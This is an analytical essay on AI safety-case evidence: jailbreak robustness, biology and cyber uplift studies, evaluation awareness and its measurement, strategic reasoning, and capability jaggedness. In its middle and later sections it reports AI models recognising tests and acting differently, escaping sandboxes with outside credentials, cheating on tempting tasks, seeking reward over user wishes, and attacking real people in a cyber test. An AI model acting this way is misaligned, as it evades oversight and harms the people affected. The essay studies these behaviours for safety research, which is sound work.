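Safeguards have improved but are still not secure. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request it tried, and could not verify how well OpenAI's later fixes worked. Six hours is close to the 2025 figure for biology. Davies had found other kinds of harmful output much easier to elicit, so strong protection may be spreading to cybersecurity, though the models differ too much for a firm comparison. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak will be a less reassuring measure of security.

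All these results concern human attackers, so they are little evidence that a company could contain a model trying to get past its own safeguards.

For misuse, the bigger threat to the arguments' independence may be the developer's judgement. Companies invest most in safeguards for models they believe are dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If a biology test underestimates a model, its developer may wrongly keep the inability argument and also build safeguards that are too weak. The two arguments could then fail together even though refusal and biological knowledge are separate abilities. A developer could reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard for safeguards that doesn't depend on the biology result.

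## Does dangerous knowledge rise with general ability?

In Ai2's comparison, models with better general reasoning knew far more of the dangerous material in WMDP, which suggests the inability argument about misuse weakens as models improve. But WMDP is a multiple-choice exam, and a model that scores well on it may not be able to help someone produce a pathogen or break into a network.

### Recall, troubleshooting and execution

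People often use "dangerous knowledge" for three different abilities, which need different tests.

- **Recall** is knowing facts about a subject. Multiple-choice exams such as WMDP mostly measure this. The UK AI Security Institute has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, which test recall along with some reasoning about how to design experiments.
- **Troubleshooting** is working out why a practical procedure failed and how to fix it. The Virology Capabilities Test describes problems from virology laboratories and asks the test-taker to pick out every correct statement about them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite a result in which a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on this test, even within their own specialities.
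- **Execution** is carrying out a long task from start to finish. In cybersecurity, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to chain many steps into a complete attack. Execution is harder to test in biology because someone has to do the physical work.

Troubleshooting tests are still written tests, and their questions usually supply the details that someone in a real laboratory would first have to notice. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tried to capture this with 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. They gave AI agents everything the laboratory knew at the time and asked for the next step. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for a good decision.

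One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it. This is a problem for an inability argument, because an attacker with some training might be able to supply the hint. A low score for an agent working alone is therefore better evidence about the risk from novices than about the risk from people who know roughly what to ask.

### When models reached expert level

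The UK institute's December 2025 trends report gives approximate dates for several of these abilities. The last row of the table comes from the institute's later tests.

| Ability | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Answering open-ended biology questions | Beat the experts' average score | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting experiments from a written description | Beat the experts' average score | Mid-2024 |
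| Writing laboratory protocols | First feasible protocols | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting experiments from images | Beat the experts' average score | Mid-2025 |
| Short, self-contained cyber tasks | First success at a task that usually needs 10 years of experience | 2025 |
| Multi-stage attack on a simulated network | First complete attacks on both of the institute's ranges | 2026 |

Scores kept rising after these dates. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than biology experts on the open-ended questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting. Chemistry was behind biology but catching up quickly. In cybersecurity, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and half of them two years later.

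The biology and cyber milestones are too different to show that models became experts in biology a year before they became experts in cyber. The biology experts averaged only 38% on the open-ended questions, so beating them did not require a near-perfect score. A model could reach the cyber milestone by completing just one very hard task, even if it failed most of the others.

Within each subject, models generally answered questions well before they could complete long tasks. In late 2025 they could find the DNA sequences needed for a design in online databases, but struggled to assemble the whole design in the right order. Of the first three stages of a simulated network attack, they could often complete the easiest but rarely the other two. A single general ability would produce this order if long tasks are harder, but so would separate abilities for answering questions and completing long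 tasks, if developers had started working on the second later.

The pace of improvement is a little more informative. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas its November 2025 estimate was every eight months. METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period. The similar rates suggest that cyber execution has been rising along with general skill at software. Hacking is partly a software skill, though, so we should expect some agreement even if abilities in less closely related subjects are separate.

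The 2026 evidence seems to show a smaller rise in biology. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, on every cyber evaluation in its system card. In biology the two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capability compared with earlier models, and no distinct step up.

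This might mean that biology has started to diverge from the other abilities. But the models compared were released close together, and "equalled or beat" could describe a very small gain in cyber. Scores on biology tests may also have less room to rise now that models beat most experts.

### The Mythos spike

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best-known case of one dangerous ability apparently jumping ahead of general ability. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it gave selected organisations access first, to let them find and fix flaws in their own software.

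Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and separated two skills that an attacker needs. The first is finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software. The second is developing exploits, which means working out how to use a known weakness, for example to run your own code on someone else's computer.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

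The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview reported one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives to the maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

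Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend, but this would show that cyber is a separate dimension only if the model was further ahead in cyber than in other subjects. If it was seven months ahead in everything, its cyber score is what we would expect from a single general ability.

There are signs that Mythos Preview was ahead more generally. Adding it to METR's software results shortens the doubling time slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0, although one model can't move a fitted trend much. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but had crossed a threshold at which cyber skills become frightening. A small improvement can have a large practical effect if it takes a model from almost finishing an attack to finishing it.

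The kind of task on which the model improved also suggests a gain in general ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges but significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A later version of the model completed one of the institute's two cyber ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six of 10 attempts. It completed the other, which no model had solved before, in three of 10. Skill at long tasks is useful in many subjects, so this looks more like a gain in execution than in knowledge about hacking.

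Other models also caught up quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview had improved most. The score came out in September 2026, five months after Anthropic's announcement and within the seven-month lead that Epoch AI had estimated. Astra also led in computer use, science and professional work. OpenAI could have trained it specifically on exploits, so this doesn't rule out a separate dimension, but Mythos Preview was more likely ahead on a trend that other models were already following.

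A capability that arrives earlier than the trend predicts can still damage a safety case. A developer that used the trend to schedule its safeguards would have been about seven months late.

### Do models help novices in practice?

The inability argument for misuse is about what a person can do with a model's help, which benchmarks of the model's own abilities don't measure. The best evidence comes from controlled studies that give some novices AI models and others only the internet.

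Models help people a lot on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested 10 people without a science background on written biology questions and 47 people with technical backgrounds on longer tasks, most of which involved programming. Participants could use several leading models from mid-2025 and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts who had only the internet.

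The models often did better by themselves than with a novice using them. They also didn't help on a virology design task for which everyone received the key paper. Participants without models scored 58% and those with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper turned the task from finding knowledge into interpreting it. That fits the idea that much of the models' benefit came from access to written knowledge, although participants had accidentally received incomplete instructions for this task.

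The UK institute found a similar effect on planning. Non-experts who used models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who used only the internet.

Results from real laboratories are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, in which 153 novices worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

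Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish it.

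The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but few people in either group did. As a result, even if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

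Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and some skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a third explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations: the models often gave wrong advice. In one task, people could choose materials and a method entirely on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only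 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

The people who chose correctly may have been more careful generally, so 41% may overstate how well the others would have done. Still, part of what looked like a lack of practical skill was a failure of the models' knowledge and reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A similar trial with current models could therefore show a larger benefit.

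### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, dangerous knowledge is just general ability applied to a dangerous subject. The WMDP correlation supports this, as do the similar rates of improvement in cyber and software. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AISI says that as general agents improve at coding and scientific reasoning, they should get better at recreating specialised biological AI tools, some of whose developers withhold details to prevent misuse. Better coding could then give a model new biological capabilities even if its developer added no biology to its training.

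This reading can't be strictly true, because data filtering can remove knowledge of a subject while leaving other abilities mostly intact. But it seems right that models' dangerous knowledge will grow with their general ability unless the developer takes special steps to prevent it.

On the other reading, written knowledge follows general ability but practical skill doesn't. The novice studies give this some support. Models multiplied novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks by about 3.5, but their success in the laboratory by only about 1.4. The tasks and participants were too different for an exact comparison. The pattern seems similar for trained scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

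The cyber results are evidence against a general split between knowledge and execution. Models' execution lagged behind their knowledge in 2025, but a year later they were completing whole simulated attacks. Biology differs because the attacker has to do much of the execution by hand, and a better model doesn't directly improve anyone's manual skill. It can give better advice, though, and the reanalysis suggests that bad advice was a substantial part of the problem. Laboratory automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the system card covers Sequitur Research's exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself.

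The inability argument therefore probably weakens in both biology and cybersecurity as models become more generally able, but faster in cybersecurity. In biology, the argument is still partly supported by the difficulty of laboratory work, which depends on the attacker as well as the model. That support remains even if a model learns to recognise tests or evade monitors, so it is at least partly independent of the safeguard and propensity arguments.

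Developers will struggle to keep the evidence for this support up to date. METR (2026) puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and says the trial took a team of four more than a year. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. A safety case that cites such a trial will usually rely on evidence about models older than the one the developer wants to release.

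## Do situational awareness and strategic reasoning rise with general ability?

The need for hands-on laboratory work limits how much a better model can help someone make a pathogen, but a model can recognise a test or plan around an opponent without any physical work. Both of these abilities seem to have grown in recent generations of leading models. Recognising tests, or evaluation awareness, depends heavily on how developers train a model and only loosely on its size, while planning over many steps has risen quite closely with general ability. A model's tendency to use these abilities against its overseers is separate from the abilities themselves and has changed sharply from one release to the next.

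### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A model that recognises tests could mislead its developer about several safety arguments at once, so researchers have tried hard to measure this ability. They have looked for it in three places:

- **Internal signals:** whether the numbers a model computes as it reads a text, called its activations, differ between tests and real use.
- **Stated judgements:** whether the model answers correctly when someone asks if a conversation comes from a test.
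- **Changed behaviour:** whether the model acts differently when a task carries signs of being a test.

The usual tool for finding internal signals is a linear probe. Researchers build and check one in four steps:

1. They give the model 203 pairs of short examples. One example in each pair represents a test and the other represents real use.
2. At each layer of the model, they average the activations for the test examples and for the real-use examples. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*.
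3. They show the model 400 new texts, half of each kind, and calculate how far each text's activations *h* lie along that direction: score = average of *h* · *v* over the text.
4. They use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate tests from real use, and report the result for the best layer.

A high AUROC shows that the model's activations contain information that separates tests from real requests, but not that the model uses this information. Tests and real requests also tend to differ in wording and layout, so the probe might be detecting only those differences in style.

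### The disputed scaling law

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) probed 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It reported that the signal of evaluation awareness follows a power law, growing by a fixed proportion each time model size grows by a given factor. If this held generally, developers could forecast how well their next model would recognise tests, and their tests would become steadily less reliable as models grew.

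The evidence for a law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues show a smoothed trend line but report no exponent. Apart from Qwen models, they name only ten models, five from Gemma 3 and at most two from any other family. Two points can't show the shape of a curve, and the largest Gemma 3 model departed from its family's pattern. They also left out the Qwen 2.5 family, in which the signal didn't grow with size and peaked in unusual layers. They explain that Qwen's training data may have included some of the benchmarks, but leaving out a family because its results look odd makes models seem more regular than they are.

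In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe on 11 models, including six from Qwen 2.5. He also asked each model whether each of the 400 texts came from a test or from deployment. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Internal signal (best AUROC) | Correct when asked |
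|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 52% |

Neither Qwen 2.5 nor Gemma 2 follows a power law. With 400 texts, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so some of the variation within Qwen is probably noise. Gemma 2's fall of 0.17 is much too large to be noise. The smallest Llama model has the strongest internal signal of all, but does no better than guessing when asked.

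Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the 400 questions. Models that had should have been able to complete a question from its first 60%, and should have predicted its wording better than that of similar questions. No model family did either. The models may still have learned about AI testing in general from their training data, but for safety purposes, evaluation awareness learned that way still counts.

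The two studies mostly used different models, so signal strength could still rise roughly with model size across many families. But a developer couldn't rely on that tendency to predict the signal in any particular model. In the Gemma 2 family, for example, the largest model had a weaker signal than the smallest.

### Training matters more than size

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested a larger sample of 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They showed the models 500 conversations and asked whether each was a test. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

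Each tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07. At that rate, a model would need about 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, or more than 400 billion, to match people through size alone. Instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family, so its largest effect was greater than that of a hundredfold increase in size. Letting models reason before they answered made no reliable difference.

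Some of the gain from instruction tuning may come from models getting better at answering the question rather than at recognising tests. A model without this training is built to continue a text and may not try to answer the question.

Much of the apparent awareness was also just recognition of format. Nayan and colleagues used another set of 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, including real requests laid out like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than chance. This model labelled almost all the benchmark-style prompts as tests, whether they were tests or real requests. A developer could probably avoid this kind of detection by making its tests look like ordinary requests.

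Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation. Models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by the framing of a harmful request (−0.79), and model size did not explain this. Success at judging conversations was almost unrelated to success on the prompts that separated format from purpose (−0.18) and to the strength of the internal signal (−0.11).

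This probably understates how closely the measures are related. With about 35 models, we can't distinguish a correlation below about 0.33 from chance. Many models also scored so close to random guessing that the differences between them are largely noise, which pulls correlations towards zero. Still, if evaluation awareness were a single strong ability, we would expect more than one clear correlation in 15.

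### Why signals, judgements and behaviour disagree

A model can contain information that it fails to use in its answers. When Nayan and colleagues reworded some questions about whether a model was under oversight, a Gemma 2 model's accuracy fell from 58% to 34%. A probe could still separate tests from real use almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

To answer correctly, a model must also understand the question and reply in a usable form, and these skills are separate from recognising tests. Manek could interpret only 60% of the smallest Llama model's answers, so that model's poor score is partly a failure to follow instructions.

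To behave differently in a test, a model also needs some idea of how to act in one. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks containing warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what we would expect from models that behave well only when checked. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

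Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models believed about the test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the test's true purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. So recognising a test may matter less than guessing what it measures. If later models get better at guessing, their test results will improve even if their behaviour in real use stays the same.

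Nayan and colleagues found a related pattern when they gave harmful requests to 35 smaller models. On average, the models complied with 18% of the requests. This fell to 13% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and to 12% when it said the situation was real. Since the two statements had nearly the same effect, the models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt suggested that the answer mattered.

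A model's stated judgement may not guide its actions either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

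### Evaluation awareness in leading models

Evidence from the leading developers' models points more clearly towards an increase. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever a grader scores highly when a model attempts tasks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable, and that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

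For more recent Claude models, Anthropic has looked for awareness in internal signals as well as in what the models write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with access to a model's internal workings reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Scores reached the threshold in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

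Before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

We can't combine these figures into one trend, because they count different things. A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and can believe it without acting on that belief. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant but not always put into words. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more than earlier models did, although it was less capable than recent Opus and Mythos models. How often a model mentions tests therefore depends on more than its general ability.

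Most of these figures also lack a comparison with real use. If a model suspects a test in a share *t* of tests and a share *f* of real tasks, the AUROC of its suspicion is

½ + (*t* − *f*)/2

A model that flags 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks as possible tests has an AUROC of only 0.53. A model that flags 21% of tests and 1% of real tasks has an AUROC of 0.60, so it is better at distinguishing tests from real tasks even though it flags fewer of both.

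This matters for the propensity argument because tests of propensity are misleading mainly when the model suspects it is being tested much more often in tests than in real use. If it is almost equally suspicious in both, its good behaviour in tests should mostly carry over to real use. The danger is then that the model treats a real system as a simulation and does real damage, as Mythos 5 did.

### Why small open models may be a poor guide

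Several differences make it hard to apply the results from small open models to leading ones.

Nayan and colleagues found that models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance, so the gain of 0.07 per tenfold increase mostly reflects the ability's early growth. Later gains could be larger, or could shrink as models approach a perfect score.

Leading models have also had much more reinforcement learning on long tasks, which could teach a model to pay attention to how someone will grade its work. Instruction tuning mattered more than size among the small models. If other training has similarly large effects, a trend based on parameter count will miss most of the change.

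The tests also differ. The small models usually judged a short text, which gives few clues beyond wording and format. A leading model on a long task may notice that a company's files are oddly sparse, or that an opportunity to misbehave is too convenient. A developer would find it harder to remove all such clues than to change the layout of a question.

Whether a model is open is probably not the deciding factor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found the open models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated. Both are far more capable than the small models in these studies.

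The small models showed that researchers can't assume an internal signal, a stated judgement and a change in behaviour measure the same thing. That finding probably does carry over to frontier models, whose results show similar gaps. For the growth rate, the evidence from frontier models should count for more than the evidence from small ones, even though it is less systematic.

### Awareness compared with other abilities

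*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared awareness with general ability more directly. It tested 18 models on 14,381 questions about their own thinking, themselves, other people and their situation. Its version of situational awareness includes telling apart stages such as evaluation and deployment, but also causal inference, recognising misuse and planning, so a high score doesn't show that a model is good at detecting tests.

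The 18 models had overall scores from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and more advanced models generally scored higher. Li and colleagues still conclude that awareness is a distinct capability. Their main example is that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena but differ by 24.2 in awareness. The 24.2 is presumably a percentage difference, since the best and worst models were only 20.3 points apart. One pair chosen for its large gap is weak evidence about models in general.

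The spread of the scores suggests that the four kinds of awareness are moderately correlated. The standard deviation across models was between 6.8 and 9.6 points for each kind, and 6.5 for their average. If each kind had a standard deviation of about 8, the standard deviation of the average would be 4 if the kinds were unrelated and 8 if they were perfectly correlated. A figure of 6.5 implies an average correlation of about 0.5. However, models with higher overall scores tended to be worse at reporting which facts they had used to solve a problem, and gave less consistent answers to questions about themselves.

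The median model beat people on only one of the tested abilities, judging the stage a text came from. That seems to conflict with Nayan and colleagues' finding that people were better than every open model at recognising tests. But the tasks differ, and Li and colleagues' human comparison used only 153 questions and 36 people. Li and colleagues also tested several large commercial systems, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

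### Planning, with and without an opponent

The evidence that strategic reasoning rises with general ability is much stronger for planning than for dealing with others. Ho and colleagues' time-horizon predictions and AISI's cyber results both suggest that models which do well on ordinary benchmarks can usually complete longer tasks.

A small general improvement can also produce a large change in results on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like one of AISI's simulated attacks, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed 19% of the time (0.95³²), and one that gets each step right 98% of the time would succeed 52% of the time. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real models can often notice and repair their mistakes. Still, a sudden jump in completed attacks doesn't have to come from a new planning ability.

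Most of these tasks don't have an opponent who adapts. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this with stories in which one character has beliefs about another's beliefs. The median model beat the best human group by 26.9% on social awareness as a whole, which includes these stories. Predicting how others will respond requires some understanding of what they know and want, so this result suggests that models have part of what strategic reasoning needs. But following a story is much easier than predicting how a real person or monitor will react to a plan.

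Games and negotiations test strategic reasoning more directly, but their scores are easy to misread. Training on one game can produce strategic skill without general ability, as it did with AlphaGo. Ratings from matches between models are also relative, so they don't change if every model in the league improves equally. To compare generations of models, researchers would need fixed opponents and games that developers haven't used for training.

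For a safety case, strategic reasoning matters most when it is directed against the model's overseers. Hobbhahn describes models that reason explicitly about what their grader wants, a simple form of strategic reasoning. AISI also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so overseers could become less able to see such reasoning even if it doesn't improve.

Strategic reasoning therefore seems likely to rise with general ability, since planning does and understanding other people probably does too. It is much less certain how closely the combination of these two skills tracks general ability. A developer shouldn't assume that a model that plans well in a fixed environment will plan equally well against an alert opponent, but assuming that it can't would be riskier.

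### Ability and inclination

A model may understand what its grader wants without caring about it. In ordinary training it is hard to tell whether a model cares, because work that satisfies the user usually satisfies the grader too.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) measured inclination separately from ability. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then measured whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. This shows that reinforcement learning can increase an inclination as well as an ability, although a released model would also have had safety training.

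*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why traits like this spread. Its framework predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Practice on a greater variety of tasks gives a strategy that works on every kind of task a much larger advantage over a trick that works on only one. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among the kinds of task. The trick can earn reward in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds of task, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000 kinds. The general strategy can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in either case.

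If the prediction is right, training choices could themselves be a common cause of general capability and a tendency to please graders. Developers want varied training because it should make models more generally capable, and the same variety might make them more inclined to please graders. The result would depend on what the graders reward, though. Doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and varied training should encourage it too if graders reliably reward it and nothing else.

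Recent Claude models show that a harmful inclination can also fall while ability rises. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Yet Mythos 5.2 was better at finding software vulnerabilities, as *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also notes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes improvements in coding and reasoning. If this inclination simply came with ability, the rate should have gone up.

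However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether training or evaluation awareness explained the better behaviour of newer models. Suspicion could explain the whole fall if Mythos 5.2 were as inclined to leave the sandbox as Mythos 5 but never did so when it suspected a test. It would then have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios (1 − 3.1/39).

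This isn't absurd given AISI's figure of 96%, although that figure comes from a different test and counts every run in which the model considered the possibility. Opus 5.5 is evidence against it. Its sandbox rate was almost the same as Mythos 5.2's, but it voiced less suspicion, and awareness shaped its choices less often in Anthropic's audits. Improved training therefore probably explains a good part of the fall.

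There is also some evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%.

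Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other tempting tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws. It made false or exaggerated claims about as often as Opus 5.5 did. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. They may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test changes little, since a sentence about measuring behaviour also hints at the test's purpose.

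For a safety case, the low sandbox figures are encouraging evidence about propensity, but they can't show how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Results like the 39% for Mythos 5 are more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasoned that nothing was real, because models can reach that conclusion through invalid reasoning, even when their targets are real people.

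## Do capability profiles become more even from one model generation to the next?

A model's capability profile is jagged if the model is much better at some tasks than at others, usually relative to human performance. Recent models have improved in several areas where their predecessors were weak, so their scores look more even, though part of this is because the tests no longer have enough hard questions. Vision is still the clearest weakness, but it matters less for a safety case than the size of the gap suggests, because most of the harms a safety case considers require little or no vision.

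### Measuring jaggedness against people

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index that anyone can calculate in three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result, *z*, is how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the average person.
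2. Clip extreme results at a limit such as 3, so that a *z* of 7 counts as 3.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all *N* tasks: J = √(Σ(*z* − *z̄*)² / *N*).

A model has a J of 0 if it is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task, so an even model can be useless or superhuman.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's Gemini models. The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a 15-question contest, and the visual test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

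| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 41% (*z* = −1.02) |
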